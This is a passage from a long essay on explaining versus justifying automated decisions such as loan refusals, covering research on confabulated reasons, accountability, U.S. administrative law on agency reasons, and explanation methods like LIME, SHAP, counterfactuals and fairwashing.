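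Perhaps she would, but only because she already has a fixed rule in mind, which Sam's banker lacked. An audit of past decisions also can't reveal the hidden threshold until an applicant like this turns up, but somebody with access to the model could find it on the first day by submitting a made-up application with a score of 705.

The banker matters just as much when people want to plan ahead. The defenders admit that a justification can give wrong advice about how to change the model's output. They think this is harmless because the applicant has to satisfy the banker, who will apply reasonable standards, and because Sam can work on his credit score but can't stop being black. That defence doesn't work when software decides alone. An applicant who moves to a cheaper flat because a letter cited housing costs may still be rejected, since no banker will consider the change.

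### Standards about how a decision comes about

The defenders argue that knowing how a system reached its output is irrelevant to whether the decision meets the right standards. This holds for standards that concern only results, but the argument is harder to apply to standards that govern what a decision may take into account.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also prefer justification to explanation, and compare justification to the work of an American appeals court. An appellate judge usually takes the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the stated reasons contain legal errors. She doesn't ask, for example, whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. Savulescu also helped to develop the two-part design, but here he and his co-authors would leave justification mostly to people. They think machines retrieve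 facts well but are not so good at adjudicating between competing values.

Babic and colleagues make an exception to their analogy for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, which they accept would be relevant. The reasoning behind this exception applies beyond bribery. A bribe matters because the law forbids bribes from influencing judgments, even when the judgment is otherwise defensible. They also accept that people may want race and religion kept out of decisions about donated kidneys regardless of the consequences. Showing that a decision meets this standard requires knowing what went into it.

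Two of their examples suggest that a good justification can't replace a true explanation. In one, a queue for kidneys contains 50 young, healthy black patients and 50 older white patients in poor health, and all the white patients come first. They find this hard to justify, but suggest that someone could defend it if the order had come from coin flips. That defence works only if somebody really flipped the coins. In the other, a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use this to show that understanding a system needn't lead people to trust it. People would be right to distrust this one, and they could do so because they knew about the car, which they wouldn't have learned from a well-argued letter about medical need.

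Babic and colleagues concede that decision-makers can give false justifications. They still see requiring justifications as a check on power, because it forces decision-makers to commit to something that others can challenge. But they also warn that justifications can serve as an "opiate for the masses", and they would reconsider requiring them wherever this pacifying effect was the best argument for doing so.

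### A legal case for justification

Górski also supports justification, but on the ground that technical explanations fail the people who receive them. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. The explanation must cover the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing. Górski argues that "explanation" here should include a legal justification.

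Górski's reason is that developers made most explanation methods for their own use, to find faults in models. In research he cites, including his own, lawyers saw texts in which software had marked the fragments that mattered most to its classification, and they were unsure how to interpret them. Even accurate figures can confuse people. For example, income may carry half the weight in a model overall, while credit history decides a particular case. Górski calls compliance through such methods a "regulatory fiction".

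He also uses the analogy with judges. A Polish court may consult an expert and in practice rarely departs from the expert's opinion, but it can't justify its judgment merely by noting that an expert has decided. Likewise, a bank that buys a credit score shouldn't be able to justify its decision merely by citing the score. It should give both the applicant and the bodies that supervise it the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them.

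This is a good argument that technical explanations are insufficient. But it doesn't follow that a justification may depart from how the system decided, and Górski's plans suggest he wouldn't want it to. He thinks a language model could write the justification from the details of the case and the output of technical explanation methods. Because such models can present false information as fact, he would add a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge of how the system works.

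The directive gives another reason to keep justification and explanation together. It requires lenders to assess consumers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If a lender's score depends on an old list of postcodes, a good argument about income doesn't show that the lender complied.

### Justifying the whole system

Other proposals would have organisations justify the system to the public instead of arguing for each decision. One of them, known as design publicity, asks an organisation to disclose four things:

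- the system's goals and the values that constrain it
- how developers turned these into something measurable
- how well the system performs by those measures
- proof that it applies the same rule to everybody

Its proponents imagine a stadium that scans faces at the gate to keep out known terrorists. The vendor would have to disclose, for example, that its system counts admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts could then object to that weighting.

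The proposal borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions that are run impartially. Similarly, a refusal is justified if it results from a justified system that the lender applies consistently. The refusal can be justified even if the applicant would have repaid the loan, since no model predicts perfectly. An applicant may accept the system and still ask for an exception. The proponents reply that an arbitrary exception would deny other people equal respect, and that granting one to everyone who asked would defeat the system's purpose.

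Consistency alone wouldn't help Sam, because a bank can consistently apply a rule that has different thresholds for different races. But if the bank declared fairness between groups as one of its goals, it would have to publish figures comparing how it treated them, and a persuasive letter can't change those figures. Defenders of Justifiable AI object that a system's general record gives Susan no guidance when she disagrees with the system about one patient. They are right about Susan, but Sam's complaint concerns how the bank treats him compared with other people, and a better argument about his own file wouldn't answer it.

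Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* develops a similar idea for governments. Officials could justify an individual outcome, the decision rule, what the system optimises, how developers trained it, or its effects on society. Pamuk thinks existing explanation methods focus too much on individual outcomes and decision rules, and wants officials to defend the other three in public, by standards that citizens settle politically.

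Explaining individual decisions can do harm. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoke visas on that basis. Pamuk considers what would happen if students received counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the decision. A student might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases. Other students would censor themselves, and the public would still not know how the government had defined support for terrorism or how many wrongful revocations it was willing to accept.

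Pamuk's best evidence comes from the UK, where A-levels, the school-leaving exams, were cancelled because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The government used an algorithm, though not a learned one, to predict grades from each school's past results and its ranking of students. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with past years. This justification was useful because, instead of persuading people, it let them connect the choice of targets with the results, and they protested. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

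Pamuk's example of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is less favourable. The county published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool discriminates. Pamuk faults officials for never defending their goals in a forum that would reach the affected families. They probably should have, but a defence of goals couldn't settle whether the predictions are biased, which is a question of fact. It also wouldn't show a parent whether her own file contained an error.

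### Two empirical claims

The case for replacing explanations with machine-written arguments relies on two empirical claims. The first is that arguments for bad decisions are visibly weaker. The defenders of Justifiable AI reason that any attempt to justify an unjustifiable decision must contain some mistake of fact or reasoning, and they cite evidence that language models make more things up when asked to defend falsehoods. They also count a failure to draw a relevant inference as a mistake, but a reader can't see what an argument has left out unless she already knows about it. Sam's letter needn't contain a false statement or an invalid step.

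Researchers could test this claim without involving the people affected by the decisions. They would collect many decisions they knew to be right or wrong, have a model argue for each one, and ask experts who didn't know which were which to rate the arguments. If the arguments for wrong decisions were rated as highly as those for right ones, the arguments would not help anyone tell which decisions to reject. The result might change as models improve.

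The other claim is that readers notice the weakness when it is there. The arithmetic about the two systems suggests measuring how often sound arguments convince people and how often bogus ones do. Experiments on readers, covered in a later section, provide some of these figures. The answer will depend on who is reading, because some readers can check more than others. Susan can question her patient and an auditor can compare thousands of files, while a refused applicant usually has only one letter and her own finances to check it against.

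## Reasons that lead to a decision and reasons found afterwards

An auditor with thousands of files can check whether a stated reason fits a lender's decisions. It also matters whether the reason came before or after the decision. Suppose a credit officer reads a file, notes what counts for and against the applicant, and then decides. Any of her notes could change the outcome. Her colleague receives the same file with the refusal already on it and has to write the letter explaining it. He looks for facts that support a refusal and can ignore the rest.

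Someone who looks for reasons to justify a loan refusal after it has been made will nearly always find some. Suppose each applicant's file contains ten facts that a lender may properly consider, and each has a 30% chance of looking unfavourable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one looks unfavourable is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Finding a legitimate reason to refuse a particular applicant is therefore almost no evidence that the refusal was right, because the same search would have found one for nearly anybody.

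Timing is an imperfect guide to which reasons are true. The officer might ignore her notes, and her colleague might happen to pick the reason that decided the case. But only her reasons had a chance to change the decision, because his came after it was made.

### People who misreport their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't remember what led them to a decision. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

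They also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier that shows the same thing in problem-solving. People had to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third ever mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

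Nisbett and Wilson's theory is that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly have caused their response, much as an outsider would, rather than looking inward. In an experiment that supports this, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved they were, but 86% of those who read it believed it had made the scene more moving. Students who had read the version without it predicted almost exactly the same thing, so having read the description didn't make people any better at explaining its effect on them.

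On this theory, people are right about why they made a decision when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A loan officer who refuses someone over two missed payments will probably say so. She is less likely to notice the influence of an applicant's manner. In another of the experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version mostly found his accent attractive, while those who saw the cold version mostly found the same accent irritating. The students who saw the cold version insisted that the accent had put them off him.

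Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. In the stocking study, the interviewers asked which of four identical items was best, so no good reason was available. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the supporting experiments used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found clear signs that participants did have access to what had influenced them. Other psychologists defended the reports people give while they are still working on a problem, which may be more accurate than explanations given to an interviewer later.

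### Defending a choice one did not make

Another weakness of the stocking study is that it shows only a pattern across a group. Position must have influenced many of the 52 people, but nobody can say which of them gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each participant saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

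Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they said only afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. The swaps were no easier to spot when the two faces looked less alike. Participants who missed a swap then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them.

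Raters who didn't know which reports followed a swap scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those reports and the rest. Someone who reads only the stated reason therefore can't rely on its confidence or detail to tell whether the person made it up.

Participants may have noticed the switch and been too polite to mention it, though Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. Interviews are imperfect evidence here, since they rely on people reporting accurately on their own minds. The stakes were also low. Few people have firm views about which of two strangers is prettier, and they might well notice a switch in a more important choice, such as a mortgage. The same research group also found the effect with jams and teas. When they secretly switched the ones shoppers had just chosen, the shoppers detected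 no more than a third of the switches.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, a reply to critics, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. They offered their method as a way to fill that gap. The method shows that sincere people can invent reasons without knowing it, but not that they usually do. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusions about the mechanism.

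### Having to answer for a decision

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested whether people think harder when they know they will have to justify themselves. The 325 participants gave their views on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their answers to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half afterwards.

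Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. They gave a 1 to thoughts that considered only one side of an issue and a 3 to thoughts that considered two sides without connecting them.

| Expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
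| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to answer to a stranger made people's thinking more complex if they hadn't yet committed to a position, as they tried to anticipate objections. If they had already committed, it made their thinking less complex, as they looked for reasons why they were right. Uncommitted people who knew the listener's politics had the easier option of agreeing with the listener. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 5.5 when answering to a liberal, 4.4 when answering to a conservative, and 4.8 when they didn't have to answer to anyone.

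These changes were small and near the bottom of the scale, and complex thinking can still be wrong. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite studies that measured accuracy more directly and found that accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates, meaning that events they thought 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

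Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the field in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability reliably produces self-critical thinking only under special conditions. People have to learn before forming an opinion that they will answer for it. Their audience has to have unknown views, know the subject reasonably well, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy. It also has to care more about how people reached their judgement than about which judgement they reached. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (2003), Lerner and Tetlock return to when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. Accountability can worsen bias by making people so anxious to be thorough that they give weight to irrelevant details. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that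 most forms of accountability don't improve judgement at all.

Workplaces may meet these conditions less often than laboratories, because employees usually know what their boss thinks. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage the staff to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

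The colleague who writes letters for a lender is in the worst position, because he has to answer for a decision that somebody has already made and he knows what his employer wants to hear. The officer would be in a much better position if she knew before deciding that an outside reviewer would read her notes.

### The grounds an agency gave when it acted

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) set a rule against justifying a decision with reasons found afterwards. The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. Under the plan that followed, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but made the managers give up the shares for what they had paid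 plus interest. It relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of trustees.

The Court held that those decisions didn't forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers also made a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and are well placed to exploit it, and that the SEC knew from long experience how dangerous this was. The Court accepted that the SEC might have had the power to act on such grounds. But the SEC hadn't done so, and the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the SEC gave when it issued it.

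Courts don't hold every decision-maker to the reasons it gave. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeals court can affirm the result, because the appeals court could have supplied the right reason itself and sending the case back would waste time. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Agencies are different because Congress gave certain judgements to them alone, so a court that invented a policy reason for the SEC would be making the SEC's decision for it.

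The rule also keeps judicial review workable, because a court can't check a decision without knowing what the agency considered. It may also encourage officials to think about objections before they decide, though the Court didn't claim this benefit. An official has reason to do so if she knows that nobody can repair her reasons later and can't predict which judges will read them. Her situation resembles the only condition in which Tetlock and colleagues found more complex thinking, though their experiment didn't involve officials.

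Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the SEC's reasons were already clear enough. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million under their own plan. He complained that the Court was sending the case back just so the SEC could use more words, and that such demands could bog agencies down "in a quagmire of minutiae".

Later events partly proved him right. The SEC reconsidered, explained at length why purchases by managers during a reorganisation are dangerous even when everyone acts in good faith, and reached the same result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the SEC's decision in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in dissent that the order, the evidence and the legislation were all unchanged. He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience of a problem it had never faced before, and warned that judicial review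 of agencies would become "a hopeless formality".

The managers therefore gained nothing from their victory in 1943. Others gained a little, because managers could read the new reasons before buying shares and lawyers could attack them in the next case. In a 2020 case about immigrants who had arrived as children, the Court held that an agency whose reasons fall short may elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision with new reasons, but may not attach new reasons to the old decision.

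### Contrived reasons

The Chenery rule holds an agency to the reasons it gave when it made a decision. Those may not be the reasons that led to the decision, and an official who gives a false reason at the time still complies with the rule.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But documents from the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for one that would request it.

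The Court found that adding a citizenship question was within the range of reasonable choices on the evidence Ross had, so the reason he gave could have been sound even if it was not a true account of his decision. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five on this point, nevertheless concluded that the voting-rights reason seemed contrived, and returned the matter to the department. He reasoned that agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise them, and that accepting invented reasons would defeat that purpose. The government could have tried again with a different reason, but the forms were due at the printer, and it gave up the following month.

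Roberts limited the holding by accepting that officials may have political motives and needn't disclose all of them, and that courts should rarely inquire into what an official was thinking. But in this case the only stated reason didn't match the record. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He expected opponents of every policy to search for hidden motives. His concern is reasonable, since most decisions have several motives and lawsuits about them are slow. But without the internal documents, nobody could have shown that the reason was contrived.

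Language models would make the gap in the Chenery rule easier to exploit. An official could choose an outcome, have a model draft reasons for it, and then sign both. The reasons would be on record when the agency acted, so they would pass for the grounds of the decision. A long, careful opinion used to take enough work to be some evidence that somebody had considered the matter, but a fluent draft that takes a minute is much weaker evidence. A record of what the official asked the model for, and when, would be more useful to a court than the opinion.

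### Expert systems with a separate explainer

Engineers have sometimes deliberately separated the reasons a system gives from the reasoning it used. Expert systems, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, applied if-then rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. When a user asked why the system had reached a conclusion, it typically listed the rules it had applied, in order. The list accurately showed how the system had reached its conclusion and helped programmers find faulty rules, but it was often close to useless for a doctor or an engineer who just wanted to know whether to believe the conclusion.

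Michael Wick and William Thompson, in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), proposed treating explanation as a separate problem. Their explainer could reorganise the system's line of reasoning and use further knowledge of the subject to support the result. For example, a program might diagnose a patient by eliminating 40 diseases one at a time. A doctor would rather hear which three findings point to the remaining disease and how the disease produces them, even if the program never used that causal knowledge.

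Wick and Thompson's method is close to the "rational reconstruction" that Reichenbach allowed philosophers of science, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a faulty rule led the program to eliminate the right disease and settle on the wrong one. A skilful explainer might still connect the wrong disease to the patient's symptoms, and the doctor would never see the faulty rule, so the programmer still needs the list. The method did at least start from the system's actual reasoning, which the second model in Justifiable AI doesn't have to do.

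The usability argument is good, and a system can be usable without giving up the faithful record. It can show the doctor the reconstruction, labelled as a reconstruction, and keep the list of rules for anyone who needs to check.

### When writing the reasons changes the decision

Reasons found afterwards can still be sound. If the invented lender gathered default figures after a complaint, those figures might show that its postcode rule predicts defaults well. That would help the lender decide whether to keep the rule, but it wouldn't show that the lender had good grounds when it refused the applicant, or answer the questions about fairness.

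Writing reasons down can also expose a mistake. American judges say an opinion "won't write" when a judge who has already voted tries to explain the vote, finds that the argument doesn't hold together and changes her mind. The credit officer's colleague might catch a mistake in a similar way if he read a file, found nothing against the applicant and took it back to the officer. The chance of catching such mistakes is probably the best argument for requiring reasons even from people who have already decided.

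Writing reasons can expose a bad decision only if the official can reopen the decision, or reach someone who can, and notices when the reasons are weak. Organisations can easily remove both conditions. A language model that drafts the reasons takes away much of the difficulty of writing them, which would have alerted the official. One safeguard would be for officials to write a few lines before they see any draft. If they ask the model to argue for each outcome, they also shouldn't tell it which one they prefer.

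An organisation can find out whether writing reasons helps it catch mistakes by counting how often doing so leads somebody to reverse a decision. If a lender drafts reasons for 10,000 refusals and nobody reverses one as a result, either all 10,000 were right or drafting the reasons isn't helping to catch the mistakes.

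## How explanations of scoring models are computed, and why several can fit one decision

The colleague who writes refusal letters can only look through the file for reasons. Software can do better by rerunning the model on altered applications and recording what changes. This produces a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the decision by a method separate from the model that made it. Lenders with black-box models need some explanation of this kind.

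Three methods are common. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one applicant. SHAP divides her score among the facts about her. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the outcome. The invented lender doesn't need any of these methods, because its rule fits on one line, but it is a useful test of them because anyone can compare the explanation with the rule.

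### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any model, including one whose inner workings are hidden. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the application.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the result.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, and report its weights.

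The simple model is called a local surrogate, because it stands in for the black box near this one applicant. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's score, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the surrogate's complexity.

A copy of the refused applicant's record with an income of 46,000 euros scores 55, a copy with one missed payment scores 44, and a copy with an unflagged postcode scores 62. The lender's rule is itself a weighted sum, so with enough copies the surrogate recovers it exactly. The score rises by half a point per thousand euros of income and falls by ten points per missed payment and eight points for a flagged postcode.

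Most black boxes aren't weighted sums. Suppose a learned model deducts the eight points for the postcode only from people who earn less than 50,000 euros. If the software keeps its copies close to the applicant's 44,000, the surrogate will give the postcode its full eight points. If it includes many copies earning 60,000 or 70,000, the postcode will get a smaller weight, because it doesn't affect those copies' scores. Both surrogates summarise their copies correctly, and nothing about the applicant's case determines how close the copies should be. The penalty for complexity also affects the explanation, since the surrogate must drop one of the three facts if the letter has room for only two reasons.

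Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words or phrases to judge whether a product review was positive, so the researchers knew which features mattered. LIME found over 90% of them. This is good evidence that the method works when a model has a short list of true reasons, but weaker evidence about models that have no such list. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) cites research showing that nearly identical inputs can receive very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. Leonelli regards this as an unavoidable drawback of approximating a complicated model with a simple one.

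### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), explains the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. Suppose the lender's applicants earn 48,000 euros and have missed 0.5 payments on average, and 25% of them live in a flagged postcode. The average score is then 40 + 24 − 5 − 2 = 57.

| Fact | Refused applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
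|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 44 | 48 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.5 | −10 | +5 |
| Flagged postcode | 1 | 0.25 | −8 | −6 |

The contributions add up to −3, which takes the score from 57 to 54. Two of them may seem odd to someone who knows the rule. Her postcode contributes −6 rather than −8, because the average applicant already loses two points for postcode. Her clean record contributes +5, although the rule never awards points for a clean record.

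For a weighted sum, each contribution is the weight times the difference between her value and the average, provided the facts are unrelated to each other. Other models need the general method, the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Imagine revealing the applicant's facts one at a time and noting how the expected score changes. A fact's effect may depend on which others are already known, so the method goes through every possible order and gives each fact its average effect:

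φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of fact i, n is the number of facts, S runs over every set of the other facts, and v(S) is the expected score when only the facts in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

The learned model deducts eight points for a flagged postcode only when income is below 50,000 euros. An explanation can compare the applicant with one person who earns 52,000, has missed no payments and lives in an unflagged postcode. That person scores 66, which leaves a 12-point difference to divide between income and postcode. Changing that person's income to the applicant's first lowers the score by four points, and changing the postcode then lowers it by eight. If the postcode is changed first, the score stays the same, and changing income then lowers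 it by 12. Averaging the two orders gives income −8 and the postcode −4. This is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but the applicant might not guess from it that an unflagged postcode alone would have got her the loan.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this division has three properties together: the contributions add up exactly to the score, a missing fact contributes nothing, and a fact's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the fact matters more. This result settles only how to divide the difference once somebody has chosen the comparison, so it doesn't prove that the contributions are the real reasons.

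Suppose people in flagged postcodes earn 46,000 euros on average and miss as many payments as everyone else. Their average score is 50. Compared with them, the applicant gets −1 for income, +5 for her record and 0 for her postcode, because theirs are flagged too. The total is again 54, but now only her income seems to count against her. An auditor who receives SHAP values should ask which group's average they start from.

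With these figures, the assumption that the facts are unrelated also no longer holds. A flagged postcode now suggests a lower income, so revealing it first lowers the expected score by seven points, six for the deduction and one for the income. Lundberg and Lee's definition includes such links, but the calculation is much easier without them, and the values of −2, +5 and −6 above leave them out.

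### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that people could act on without having to understand the model. In their example, a lender tells someone that it refused her because she earned £30,000 and that it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000. Everything else about her stays the same in the comparison. The lender needn't disclose its model, so it has less reason to object on grounds of trade secrecy. (The EU's highest court has also discussed information of this kind, as a later section explains.)

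A counterfactual isn't an approximation. Anyone with access to the model can check one by submitting the altered application. For the refused applicant, two are true:

- If she had earned 2,000 euros more, she would have scored 55 and got the loan.
- If she had lived in an unflagged postcode, she would have scored 62 and got the loan.

A lender can truthfully give her only the first explanation, and it could do so without meaning to hide anything. Software often searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision, so it needs a way to compare euros with postcodes. One option is to divide each change by that fact's standard deviation, which measures how much it varies between applicants. If the standard deviation of income is 16,000 euros, a rise of 2,000 euros counts as 0.125. A quarter of applicants have a flagged postcode, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.43, so a change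 of postcode counts as about 2.3. The search will therefore return the rise in income and leave out the change of postcode.

Wachter and colleagues don't prescribe a measure of closeness. They suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single closest one, and that the choice might depend on which facts a person can change. Focusing on those facts makes sense for someone who wants to do better next time, but a person challenging a decision may care most about facts she can't change. The Finnish applicant could do little about his gender or mother tongue, and a list of things he could work on would have omitted the grounds on which he won his case.

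### High agreement and fairwashing

Surrogates can also describe a whole model instead of its behavior for cases similar to one applicant's. Developers often judge such a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases where its result matches the model's. High fidelity makes it useful for predicting what the model will do, but several surrogates with different reasons can all have high fidelity.

Suppose that 250 of the lender's last 1,000 applicants live in flagged postcodes, and that 60 of them were refused only because of the deduction. A surrogate that keeps the rest of the rule but ignores postcodes will match the lender's decisions for the other 940 applicants, so its fidelity is 94% even though it is wrong about every applicant whose postcode changed the decision.

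Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can give the wrong reasons. If all the flagged postcodes, and no others, shared a telephone prefix, a surrogate that deducted eight points for the prefix would match the lender's model on every applicant. To tell the two rules apart, somebody would have to submit a made-up application with a flagged postcode and a different prefix.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a dishonest company could exploit this freedom to choose among explanations. They define "fairwashing" as promoting a false impression that a model is fair. One of their models used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and the share it predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They produced a simple explanation that agreed with the model in about 91% of cases but had a gap of less than six points.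 For a second model, which predicted reoffending in Florida, the best explanation agreed in only 75% of cases, so an auditor might well have rejected it.

A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), covered four datasets. Explanations less than half as unfair as the models agreed with the models' decisions in more than 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% of cases respectively, not much less often than honest explanations did. Most of these explanations did about as well on people they hadn't been fitted to, so an auditor can't rely on new cases to expose them. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone can mislead, and suggest also measuring how much fairness varies among explanations that agree closely with the model.

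These experiments used public datasets, so they show what a company could do but not how often companies do it. They also concern auditors who judge a model by an explanation of it. An auditor who has the model's decisions can directly measure how they differ between men and women.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

A refused applicant can try to change her circumstances or argue that the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König call the first option "recourse" and the second "contestability" in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). They argue that common explanation methods help much less with contestability.

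Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose chance of repaying is above 90%, given the facts it collects. By the lender's own standard, a refusal is mistaken if people with the applicant's facts have a better chance than that and the model underestimated it.

Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a well-known set of German credit records. A model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make a loan easier to get, so the model must be wrong somewhere. But the applicant can't tell whether the model was wrong to refuse the smaller loan or would be wrong to approve the larger one. The researchers prove a similar limitation for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds facts sufficient to fix the decision for similar applicants. Even if a person's intuitions about lending are correct, a conflict between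 them and the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about this case or a similar one. The proofs don't cover SHAP, though the researchers expect their conclusion to hold for other methods too.

The model in this example performed poorly. It judged 68% of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. A better model would probably produce fewer such oddities, so applicants would have even less evidence for contesting a decision.

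Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should carry more weight, one of which is disagreement among equally good models. Because training starts from arbitrary numbers, the same procedure and data can produce many models that are about equally accurate. If 70 out of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Unless the lender has a reason to think its own model is better than the rest, the chance that its decision was mistaken is at least about 30%. This wouldn't prove that refusing her was a mistake, but it would be a good reason for a human to review the decision. Agreement between the models is less informative, because all 100 could have learned the same outdated pattern from the same old loans.

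An applicant could also show that the lender has her facts wrong. If it recorded her income as 44,000 euros and she can prove that it is 46,000, she qualifies under its own rule. To find such mistakes, she has to see the data the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her try a limited number of other values in the model. Finally, she could offer relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, but she would have to persuade the lender that it makes her sufficiently likely to repay.

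All of this could be expensive. Lenders would have to train extra models and answer applicants' submissions, and they would risk exposing their software. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't support challenges to its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them.

They deliberately leave objections to the lender's standard itself out of their argument, including the invented applicant's best one. The counterfactual about her postcode would support a discrimination complaint, though it doesn't show that the lender misjudged her risk. Letting her try other values in the model would be even better, because she could change the postcode herself and wouldn't depend on which counterfactual the lender chose to send.

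### Finding faults and getting the loan

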